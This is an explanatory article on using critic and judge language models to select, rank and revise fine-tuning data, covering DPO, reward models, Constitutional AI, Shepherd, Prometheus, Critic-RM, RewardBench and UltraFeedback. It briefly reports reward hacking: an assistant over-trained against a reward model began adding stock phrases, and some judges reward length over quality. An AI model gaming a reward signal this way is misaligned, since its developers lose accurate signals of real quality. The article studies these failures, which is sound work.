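# Using critic and judge language models to filter and rank training data

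## What selecting training data with a model involves

Model-based data selection uses one language model to choose training data for another. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge, mostly unsorted body of writing. Its developers then train it on a smaller collection of prompts and responses so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Other language models now write many of those responses. Some are wrong or miss the point, and there are far too many for people to read, so developers use a model to assess them.

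### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a developer wants training data for the prompt "Explain in two sentences, for a ten-year-old, why ice floats on water." A model generates four candidate responses. A judge model (a language model that scores responses or picks the best of several) then rates each from 1 to 5 and ranks all four.

| | Response | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | When water freezes it spreads out, so a block of ice weighs less than a block of water the same size. Anything that weighs less than the same-sized block of water floats. | 5 | 1 |
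| B | Ice is colder than water, and cold things rise. Warm things sink to the bottom. | 1 | 4 |
| C | Ice has a density of about 0.917 g/cm³, against roughly 1 g/cm³ for liquid water. Hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open hexagonal lattice. | 3 | 3 |
| D | Ice floats because it is lighter than water. | 3 | 2 |

The scores come from direct assessment, in which the judge sees one response at a time and rates it on a fixed scale, usually with a rubric that describes what each score means. The ranks come from listwise ranking, in which the judge sees three or more responses together. C and D have the same score, so only the ranking separates them. A developer who needed to compare only those two could have asked for a pairwise comparison.

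A critic model produces text instead of a number. For response C, it might write, "The facts are right, but a ten-year-old will not know what a hydrogen bond or a lattice is. Explain that ice takes up more room than the water it came from." A revision is a response edited to address the critique.

The simplest option is to keep A and discard the other three responses. This is best-of-n selection, with n equal to four. The developer then uses A for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses by making each successive word more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use the judge's score, so A counts as much as any other example that was kept, and B has no effect on the training.

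The alternative is to keep a bad response as well. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen (here A) and the other rejected (say B). Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on such pairs directly. In the description that the Japanese research group LLM-jp gives in its *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), DPO raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other while keeping the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. The quantity that training minimises is

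loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B)) ] )

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, p₀ is the probability under the frozen reference copy, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. Only the gap between A and B enters the formula. So the choice of rejected response matters a good deal: A against B contrasts a true explanation with a false one, while A against C is mostly a lesson in talking to children.

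The same pair can instead train a reward model, which outputs one number, r, for the quality of a response. The traditional version uses the Bradley–Terry model, which treats σ(r(A) − r(B)) as the probability that A beats B. Training adjusts r until those probabilities fit the labels. The language model then writes new responses, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

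### Critics, judges and reward models

One language model can do several of these jobs, which makes them easy to confuse. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) separates them by their inputs and outputs. Its model learned to answer a question, judge yes or no whether an answer has flaws, write a critique of an answer, judge yes or no whether a critique is valid and helpful, and rewrite an answer using a critique. In one example, the task is to summarise the setting of a story about a king who turns out to be "Minecraft Steve". The answer gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the setting is a video game, and the rewritten answer adds the game.

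Detecting a flaw and describing it are different abilities. Saunders and colleagues compared the two in models of different sizes and found no clear trend of critiquing catching up with detection as models get larger. They took this to mean that even large models have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. In data selection, a model's low score can therefore be correct even when its critique is useless.

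*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three judge formats and their drawbacks. Pairwise comparison can require many judgments, since n responses make n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is six for the ice example and 120 for sixteen responses. Scoring single answers takes only one judgment per answer but can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model. In the third format, the judge also receives a reference answer, a known good answer to compare against.

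A reward model resembles a judge that scores single answers. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, distinguishes reward models from pairwise judges, which look at two responses together. A reward model scores each response alone, and the one with the higher score is preferred. A reward model also has to be trained, whereas a developer can turn a general-purpose language model into a judge with only a prompt. The distinction between judges and reward models has since become less clear. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in text before it gives its verdict, and its developers cite several studies in which such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models.

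### Dropping, ranking and revising

Developers use the output of critics and judges in three ways. One is filtering, or dropping bad examples, which needs only a score and a cut-off. For LLM-jp-4, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rated every generated response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and LLM-jp kept only those that scored 5 on all five. Of 50,000 prompts from one mathematics dataset, 27,040 still had a response after filtering when the generating model reasoned briefly, 35,774 at medium effort and 31,363 at high effort. Two earlier filters, for broken formatting and for questions about the model itself, account for some of the loss. A filter this strict can remove nearly all of a category that the developer particularly wants. Of 1,462 safety prompts, 1,230 remained at medium effort but only 30 at high effort, although the final answers were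 the original ones in both cases and only the generated reasoning differed. LLM-jp repeated the remaining safety examples sixteen times in the training mix.

Ranking compares responses to the same prompt, so a hard prompt is not excluded just because every response to it is mediocre. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a dedicated pairwise judge that compares candidates against a checklist covering factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. Ranking always puts one response first, even when all of them are bad, so a developer may also want a minimum score.

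Revising can save examples that a filter would discard. Response C is factually correct, and one rewrite could make it as good as A. Revising takes at least two more model calls per example, one for the critique and one for the edit, and the edit may fail to fix the fault or may introduce another.

### Why developers use models for this

Human judgement is slow and expensive. In LLM-jp's largest source of prompts, more than 850,000 generated responses passed the filter, so the judge must have scored at least that many. At one minute each, a person working full time would need about seven years to score them. Human labels also become outdated when developers change their objective, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives avoiding the need to collect new ones as one motive for its method.

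The practice also rests on a belief that judging is easier than writing. Saunders and colleagues explicitly assumed a version of this, that checking a criticism should be simpler than evaluating the whole piece of work, just as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding one. This clearly holds for some tasks. One of their synthetic tasks asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. Finding those values may take a lot of searching, but anyone can verify a critique that points to a single unsatisfied clause. They also had evidence from ordinary text, where people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more of them when they had model-written critiques.

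The belief fails on other tasks. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. Asking it to reason first cut the failures to 6, and supplying a reference answer cut them to 3. GPT-4 could solve one elementary problem when asked separately, but went wrong when shown the mistaken answers. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result is a good reason to test the belief on each kind of task before relying on it.

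### From Constitutional AI to current recipes

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, contains most of the methods used in later work. Bai and colleagues gave a model trained only to be helpful 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. They then had it criticise its response under one of sixteen written principles and rewrite it, repeating this four times for each prompt, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions. The revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping them made little difference for large models.

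In the next phase, a model chose the less harmful of two responses, again under a written principle. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices, one for each of the 182,831 prompts, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They used the probability the model gave to each response, which worked much better than recording only a win or loss. When they trained the assistant too much against the reward model, it began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies, a kind of problem that has recurred since.

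In 2023, Zheng and colleagues made the general case for using models as judges by showing that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They were comparing finished chatbots and did not test whether the answers GPT-4 rated highly made good training data. Others soon began using judges for that purpose, and the same year they released the critic model Shepherd, the open judge model Prometheus, and UltraFeedback and Nectar, two datasets of responses that GPT-4 had scored or ranked.

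Developers' published training recipes now routinely include judge models. For *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses in 125,000 preference pairs, and a rule of thumb that used no judge supplied another 125,000, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses judges in several places. Some free-form answers to questions about videos were used for fine-tuning only if the model that wrote them also confirmed, with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, that they matched the reference. During reinforcement learning, another model verifies mathematics and science answers, and a generative reward model scores chat against rubrics. NVIDIA uses a program instead of a judge where a program can do the check, such as by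 running generated code against tests. In *FineInstructions* (2026), a small 3.8-billion-parameter judge filters synthetic question-and-answer pairs at the scale of pre-training, keeping those that score 4 or 5 out of 5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives less detail, describing fine-tuning on "high-quality, domain-specific data" followed by reinforcement learning guided by reward models. Wen and Mou (2026), in *ICLHerd*, complain that the full recipes behind the leading open-weight models are not public, so outsiders cannot say exactly how common judge-based selection is.

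### What the scores are worth in training

Some direct evidence favours selection with a model. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small Llama 2 model generally did better when trained on data that DeepSeek-V3 had filtered than when trained on randomly selected data. The advantage was uneven. Performance rose, fell and rose again as the researchers added data, and random selection was sometimes competitive at intermediate amounts. Wen and Mou also count random selection among the strong baselines.

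The Olmo 3 team started with the previous generation's preference data, which had given an average benchmark score of 55.5. Using a better judge and stronger models to write the responses left the average almost unchanged, at 55.4. The team's explanation is that nearly all the responses were now good, so chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. The average rose when the team made the rejected responses worse. Adding responses from weak models raised it to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst-scored response raised it to 57.4.

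A good response is also not always a good example to imitate. In another Olmo 3 experiment, the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 on the benchmarks, while the model in training averaged 70.3. Training the model to imitate those responses lowered its average to 64.5, but DPO on the same responses, paired with rejected ones from a tiny model, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. No judge had scored these pairs, though one would very likely have preferred the Qwen3 responses. The team suspects that those responses were weaker than the data the model had already learned from.

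Judges can also reward the wrong thing. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared responses that models revised with and without user feedback. The versions written without feedback fixed the targeted problem less often, but a pairwise judge preferred them in most settings.

A developer can test whether high scores from the judge lead to a better trained model in a particular case by training one model on the selected data and another on a random sample of the same size, then comparing the two on tasks the judge never scored. This takes far more compute than using the judge's scores alone, so the scores are often all a developer has.

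## Choosing or training a critic model

To criticise and score training data, a developer can prompt a strong general-purpose model or train a smaller one. Prompting is quick to set up, but every response costs money and the supplier controls the model. A trained critic is cheap to run and stays the same for as long as the developer keeps its weights. But training one requires finding or paying for examples of good criticism, and the critic may be accurate only on text that resembles those examples.

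### What prompting costs

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict with probabilities and writes no text, with sixteen other judges. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, cost about $12. At these prices, judging the 850,000 or more responses in LLM-jp's largest source of prompts once would cost under $40 with JEV and about $10,000 with GPT-6, assuming texts of similar length. Across 4,850 judgments from public benchmarks, JEV was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-6, the most expensive judge, by 1.1 points at half the price.

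JEV did much worse where the judge had to work something out. It trailed GPT-6 by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, and by 13.5 points on pairs where the wrong answer was written more elaborately. It also can't serve as a critic, because it produces nothing a reviser could act on.

A critic writes at least a few sentences about every response, so input prices alone understate its cost. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 prompted judges, lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at $0.60. It omits output prices because judges write short verdicts.

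A developer who only wants to drop bad examples can save more money on the judge than one who wants to rank good ones. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), cheap open models were about as good as frontier models at marking 200 proofs as pass or fail, for between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost. The frontier models were better at grading, with scores that had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.72 with human scores, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap models.

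Proprietary judges have drawbacks besides cost. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Prometheus* that outsiders cannot inspect such a model and that its supplier can change it without the user's agreement. If the supplier changes the model while a developer is building a dataset, a response that passed earlier might now fail.

### Shepherd, a critic trained on online arguments

Meta's *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early example of a trained critic, is a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on about 8,000 examples. Most of these came from people correcting each other on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and 16 subreddits, such as r/AskCulinary and r/askscience. The title of a post became the question, a top-level comment became the answer, and a reply to that comment became the critique.

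Many replies are jokes or further questions, so the team searched for keywords to find real criticism. "Incorrect" or "beg to differ" suggests that the answer is wrong, while "agree" or "indeed" suggests that it is mostly right and the reply adds something. The team also checked edit histories and kept replies if the answer's author changed the answer afterward.

A reply in the right form may still be mistaken, so the team filtered critiques by score (upvotes minus downvotes). A critique that called an answer wrong needed a score above 2 and above the answer's own score. If the critique only suggested improvements, the answer needed a score of at least 10 and the critique at least 2. The team then kept one critique per post and removed offensive language, links and images. The remaining critiques were still informal. One training example, about a feature of Internet Explorer, begins "You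 are obviously wrong, because IE9 is supposed to support CSS3 too" and ends by asking someone to kill the browser.

The other 1,317 examples came from paid experts. Each expert saw a question, a correct answer and a second answer, often from another language model, and wrote down what was wrong with the second answer. The supplier quoted $8 per example, which comes to about $10,500 for the examples the team kept. GPT-4 rated the critiques higher as the team added more of this data.

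Human judges preferred Shepherd's critiques to those of ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5 Turbo) 49.6% of the time, which is effectively a tie. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figure was 56.0%. These are good results for such a small model. In the human scores, Shepherd wrote more of the most helpful critiques than ChatGPT did, but it was also wrong more often about whether the answer was correct. Such errors harm a filter more than vague critiques do, because a wrong verdict throws away a good example or keeps a bad one.

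The experiment also tested GPT-4 as a judge of critiques, with worse results. Human raters and GPT-4 scored each critique from 1 to 7, with 4 or more meaning that the critique was right about whether the answer was correct. Alpaca, a small chat model, tended to praise everything. When an answer listed the stock market among investments with "no risk at all", Alpaca called it well structured and comprehensive. Humans gave Alpaca's critiques an average of 2.91, but GPT-4 gave them 4.69, which is above the cutoff for a correct critique.

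Part of the difference may come from the set-up, since people evaluated all the critiques of an answer together and GPT-4 evaluated them one at a time. GPT-4 did better when it compared two critiques directly, choosing Shepherd's over Alpaca's 87.0% of the time. Its verdicts also depended on the format. It gave Shepherd a lower average score than SelFee, another 7-billion-parameter critic, but chose Shepherd slightly more often in direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues recommended using GPT-4 only for pairwise comparison. However, any judge can have gaps in its knowledge that no format fixes. In one case, GPT-4 lacked the relevant fact, so it marked down the only critique that had found the error.

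### Prometheus and the value of a reference answer

Shepherd produces criticism without a score. Prometheus, an open model from the same year, writes feedback and then a score from 1 to 5, using any rubric the user supplies. Kim and colleagues trained it on the Feedback Collection, a dataset they built almost entirely with GPT-4. They wrote 50 rubrics themselves and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five responses to each instruction, one for each score, with feedback on each response. The resulting 100,000 examples included 20,000 at each score, so that the model would not learn to favour one. They also controlled for length so that it would not learn to reward long answers.

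Each example teaches the mapping

(instruction, response, reference answer, rubric) → (feedback, score)

where the reference answer is another response written to deserve a 5. The fine-tuned models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The reference answer mattered most. On new instructions with familiar rubrics, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores correlated at 0.860 with the dataset's. Without reference answers, the correlation fell to 0.642, and training on scores alone, with no written feedback, gave 0.668. Removing the rubric lowered the correlation only slightly on these instructions, from 0.860 to 0.837, but more on Vicuna Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions, where it fell from 0.457 to 0.355. Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit of reference answers to the judge not having to solve the problem itself. Reference answers are less useful for data selection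 than for testing chatbots, because a developer who already has a top-scoring answer to every prompt could train on those answers.

In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) added pairwise comparison. They paired the five responses to each instruction in all ten possible ways and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. GPT-4 wrote feedback comparing the two. This produced 200,000 further examples.

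The obvious next step was to train one model on both datasets, but this often worked worse than training on either alone. The team instead trained two copies of the same model separately and merged them. In its simplest form, the merge takes a weighted average of every parameter:

θ = α · θ(scoring) + (1 − α) · θ(comparing)

The released models use a variant of this merging method called DARE-Linear. For the larger model, built on Mixtral-8x7B, merging gave an average correlation with GPT-4 of 0.670 on three scoring benchmarks, compared with 0.595 for joint training, and average accuracy of 79.2% on three comparison benchmarks, compared with 75.3%. Merging two copies trained for the same task did not help, so the improvement seems to come from combining the two skills and not just from averaging two models. The team could not fully explain why merging works.

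### Why 0.898 became 0.555

The larger Prometheus 2 model's scores have a correlation of 0.898 with the reference scores on Feedback Bench, the test set that accompanies its own training data. Their correlation with human scores on the FLASK benchmark is lower, at 0.555.

| Test | Reference scores | Prometheus 13B | Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | GPT-4 (1106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | GPT-4 (0613) | 0.860 | 0.898 | 0.753 |
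| FLASK | GPT-4 (1106) | 0.462 | 0.659 | – |
| FLASK | Humans | 0.449 | 0.555 | 0.679 |

Most of the fall occurs before human scores are introduced. Moving from Feedback Bench to FLASK while still comparing with a version of GPT-4 lowers Prometheus 2's result from 0.898 to 0.659, and replacing GPT-4's scores with human ones accounts for the rest. Feedback Bench is easy for Prometheus because GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's questions and responses by the same procedure as the training data. Each reference score is also the score that the researchers asked GPT-4 to aim for when writing the response. Prometheus was trained to recover these target scores and GPT-4 was not, which is why GPT-4 does worse than Prometheus on a test it wrote itself. Kim and colleagues also attributed the first Prometheus model's weaker results on other benchmarks to its training instructions, which were long and detailed,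 while the instructions in those benchmarks were short.

People are also harder to predict than GPT-4, and the best result for any judge in the table on the human scores was 0.679. By that standard, 0.555 is respectable for an open model of its time, but a developer who read only the 0.898 would expect far too much from the model. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites later work that similarly found that fine-tuned judges did well in particular settings but were not general substitutes for GPT-4. Prometheus 2 can also only score from 1 to 5 or choose between two responses, so it can't use a ten-point scale, rank five responses at once or work through a checklist.

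The two Prometheus papers and the Shepherd paper measured how well their critics agreed with people or with GPT-4, or how much people liked the critics' feedback. They show that a small critic can imitate a larger judge's verdicts. None of them trained a model on data its critic had selected, so they don't show that using those verdicts produces a better model. Kim and colleagues suggested that Prometheus could act as a reward model but left this to future work.

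### Critic-RM and learning without a teacher

Prometheus and UltraCM, the critic that came with UltraFeedback, were both trained on GPT-4's feedback. This approach doesn't help a developer whose own model is already the strongest available. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces a stronger model's feedback with preference labels, most of them from people. Its method, Critic-RM, trains a model on its own critiques after filtering out those that lead to the wrong verdict.

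They started with preference pairs and had Llama 3.1 70B write ten critiques of each response, every one with a score from 1 to 10. If the rejected response had an average score as high as the chosen one's, they dropped the pair. The same model then either summarised the remaining critiques or rated them and kept the best two. Finally, they trained it to write such critiques and to output a reward after reading the response together with its critique. The loss that training minimises is

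loss = λ · (critique loss) + (1 − λ) · (reward loss)

where the reward loss is the Bradley–Terry loss of an ordinary reward model. Reward models tend to overfit if they see the same pairs many times, while critique writing benefits from more practice. The team therefore set λ to 1 for the first pass through the data and lowered it steadily to 0.1 during the second.

On RewardBench, a set of preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, the best version got 90.5% right with a single critique per response. An ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs got 86.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B with only a prompt got 84.0%. NVIDIA's much larger 340-billion-parameter reward model scored highest, at 92.0%. Training on every pair instead of only the filtered ones lowered accuracy.

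Unlike a plain reward model, Critic-RM can also help revise answers. Yu and colleagues gave its critiques to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and asked it to correct its answers to reasoning problems. The corrected answers were right 74% of the time, compared with 67% when the critiques came from the untrained 70-billion-parameter model. Critic-RM is slower than a plain reward model because it has to write a critique before it can score a response. In best-of-16 selection, it picked better responses than an ordinary reward model did, but they did not train a model on those responses.

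### Judges that reason before they answer

Many newer judges are generative reward models, which also write before giving a verdict. Several of those compared in *RightDiff* (2026), including RM-R1 and JudgeLRM, were trained to write out their reasoning and rewarded when the verdict was right. This training can also reward a judge that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason. *Judging the Justification* (2026) therefore trains an 8-billion-parameter judge on its reasons as well, and reports better results than with verdicts alone. The proprietary judges in both papers' comparisons are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so the results don't show whether a small trained judge can beat a current model with a good prompt.

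Training improves a small judge model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges of short stories, where no program can check the answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one, and used its verdicts as the correct labels for smaller judges. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering agreed with those labels 60.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised agreement to 64.7%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. In that method, the judge tried each comparison eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that matched the label.

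Unlike the studies of Shepherd, Prometheus and Critic-RM, this one also trained models with its judges. In each round, a writer model wrote two new stories for each prompt, a small judge chose the better one, and DPO trained the writer on the pair. Judges that reasoned had been more accurate at every size, but judges that only answered A or B produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges and writers, the writer's rating peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and at 803 with the reasoning judge. The writer trained with the reasoning judge later fell to 501, below the 542 of a writer trained with an untrained reasoning judge.

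This result calls for caution, partly because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. The 32-billion-parameter judge that rated the finished stories was itself an answer-only model, from the same Qwen3 family as the writers and the smaller judges. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as circular to use one family of judges for both training and final evaluation, and recommends an unrelated judge or human labels. Raychev and colleagues tried a different judge in a small follow-up, but the results were inconclusive. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to choose a judge on accuracy alone.

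### What benchmark scores can predict

RewardBench has become too easy to separate the best judges. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor from 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the judge has to find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. These are three of the results from June 2025:

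| Judge | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (trained) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (prompted) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |

The two prompted models are old now, and their successors may well do better, but a model's accuracy as a judge probably still varies by subject. A trained reward model with only 8 billion parameters had the highest average of any model listed, yet Gemini scored 12 points higher in mathematics. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat 70-billion-parameter Llama ones in mathematics, because Qwen was already good at it. A developer selecting mathematics data should therefore look at the mathematics column and ignore the average.

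Another option, between prompting a judge and training one, is to improve its instructions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sets aside 500 RewardBench 2 cases to develop written evaluation skills, then gives those skills to a prompted judge along with the responses.

The benchmark predicts some uses of a judge much better than others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The result is encouraging for best-of-n selection, but it doesn't measure what a model would learn from the selected responses.

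For reinforcement learning, the benchmark could identify poor reward models but not rank the decent ones. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different line of models than the model being trained. The team recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the top scorer. The original RewardBench was even worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.

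### Screening a judge without labels

A developer can't predict from a benchmark how well a judge will do on, say, legal questions in Portuguese, and may have no expert labels to test it with. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a series of checks for this situation in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. They tried the checks on five judges of a model that coaches dental hygiene students: three open models run locally and two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each judge scored 1,200 responses on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety.

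The developer first decides what to measure and uses a program to check whatever a program can. The next step is to look for unusable output. Gemma-4-31B failed to return 137 of its 8,400 scores, and 8% of Qwen3.8-27B's scores were not on the scale. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of the six response groups, so that score could not distinguish between responses within those groups.

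Obviously broken responses are useful for testing a critic because no expert is needed to tell that they should score badly. In this case, 35 responses ran on until they hit the length limit, mostly with repeated or unrelated text. The average score Claude gave for following instructions fell from 0.955 on normal responses to 0.271 on these. Granite-4.2-30B scored the broken responses as high as the normal ones for correctness and almost as high for relevance. A developer could create broken responses by cutting answers short or pairing them with the wrong questions.

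The team then measured how similarly the two commercial judges ranked the responses. It kept a local judge if, on at least four of the seven qualities, that judge was not detectably further from the commercial judges than they were from each other. Qwen and Gemma passed on six qualities, while Granite passed on only one. The standard was not very demanding, because the commercial judges did not agree closely with each other. The correlation between them was 0.58 for correctness and only 0.34 for safety. The comparison also used just 400 responses, so failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

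Judges with similar rankings can differ greatly in strictness. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 29% of responses full marks for correctness, and Gemma gave 84%. A filter like LLM-jp's, which keeps only responses with the top score, would produce very different datasets depending on the judge. The developer should look at each judge's distribution of scores before setting a cut-off.

Two more checks test whether a judge favours its own model family and whether the final decision changes with the judge. DeShong and colleagues found no favouritism that met their criterion. Checks of this kind cannot show that a judge is right, because judges may agree and share the same mistake. In the last stage of the procedure, which the team has not yet done, experts grade responses without seeing the judges' scores.

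Deciding when to trust a critic may not take many expert labels. Li and colleagues used about 100 per task to set a threshold for JEV's stated confidence. They accepted JEV's verdict above the threshold and passed the comparison to GPT-6 otherwise. They chose the threshold using a cautious estimate of accuracy instead of the most likely one. In their simulations, using the cautious estimate reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. Even at the $8 that Shepherd's experts charged for a written critique, 100 labels would cost $800.

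On two new sets of questions, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, but the combination of the two matched GPT-6's accuracy. It had to send 74% of the comparisons to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee. On easier material it sent 31% and saved more than half. Combining judges works only if the second is much better than the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models that cost 29 to 325 times as much as JEV, and found that all four made mistakes on the same cases.

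## Scoring responses against written criteria

A prompt that only asks a judge model to rate a response from 1 to 10 doesn't specify what a 7 means, or whether a correct answer that ignores half the question should score higher than a complete answer with a mistake. A developer can specify both in a rubric. UltraFeedback, a dataset that a team led from Tsinghua University released in 2023, applied rubrics on a large scale, and researchers were still using its scores and prompts in 2026. An error in the dataset gave some of the worst responses the highest scores.

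### Collecting varied responses

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. They drew 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 from each of two sets of largely model-written instructions. They also included every question in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Most of the rest came from FLAN, a collection of language-processing tasks.

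The UltraFeedback dataset contains 255,864 responses. Each instruction was given to four models picked at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. If all the good responses had come from GPT-4, a reward model could have learned to recognise GPT-4's style instead of quality. The pool therefore included several sizes of the same model, which tend to write in a similar style but differ in quality. The Llama 2 chat models average 3.41 out of 5 with 7 billion parameters, 3.80 with 13 billion and 3.92 with 70 billion, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's summary of the dataset, *UltraFeedback*.

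The team also gave the models hidden instructions. In one case, the model had to use phrases such as "I guess" when it was unsure, and in another, it had to end its response with its confidence as a percentage.

The strength of the models that write the responses may matter less than expected. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), training on subsets of 10,000 examples with responses from strong, middling or weak models gave average benchmark scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. The source of the prompts mattered more, with averages from 56.7 for TruthfulQA to 58.9 for FLAN, although the FLAN subset was also about 25 times as large.

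### Why the scoring prompt has four safeguards

GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues expected some of its scores to be subjective or random, so they designed the prompts to limit this.

Each aspect had its own prompt because a single question about quality is ambiguous. For example, if a model answers "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1912" when the right year is 1914, the response is honest about the model's uncertainty but not truthful. Separate scores let a developer see which fault a response has.

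Each prompt also described what the scores meant, so that GPT-4 would not apply a different standard each time. For instruction-following, the levels were roughly these:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant to the instruction |
| 2 | Addresses one part, and poorly |
| 3 | Meets the goal or the restrictions but neglects the other, or deviates slightly from both |
| 4 | Nearly matches the instruction, with minor deviations |
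| 5 | Meets every requirement |

GPT-4 saw all four responses to an instruction at once, so it could compare them. This was also cheaper, because scoring four responses on four aspects took four requests instead of sixteen. But a response's score may depend on the others shown with it. A mediocre response could get a higher score beside three bad ones, which matters if a developer later applies the same cut-off to every prompt.

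The last safeguard was a written rationale for each score. Cui and colleagues intended it to work like reasoning before an answer, but in their printed example, the ratings appear above their rationales. A language model writes in order, so a rationale that comes after the score cannot have influenced it, though it can still help a person check the score.

In that example, a user asked for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. Falcon-40B answered in two sentences, recommending the morning or afternoon and suggesting the user talk to a doctor. GPT-4 gave this answer a 3 for instruction-following because it lacked detail. A much longer response from Llama 2 70B got a 5, as did one from UltraLM-13B, the team's own chat model. GPT-4's own response got a 4, also for too little detail. The user had not asked for detail, and a judge that rewards detail may also reward length.

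A rubric for responses also doesn't measure whether the prompt was worth answering. One instruction in Stanford AIMS Lab's sample is garbled advertising for an essay-writing service. Two models replied politely and continued the discussion, and both replies scored 5.

### The critique and its overall score

Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 write a critique of each response, using a different prompt. They asked it to act as a teacher and suggest improvements without giving away the answer or adding requirements not in the instruction. It ended each critique by scoring the response's overall quality from 1 to 10.

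This scoring method lacked most of the safeguards. GPT-4 judged one response at a time, and the prompt defined only the ends of the scale, 1 as worst and 10 as best. GPT-4 did have to write its critique before the score, so it could use the critique to choose the score.

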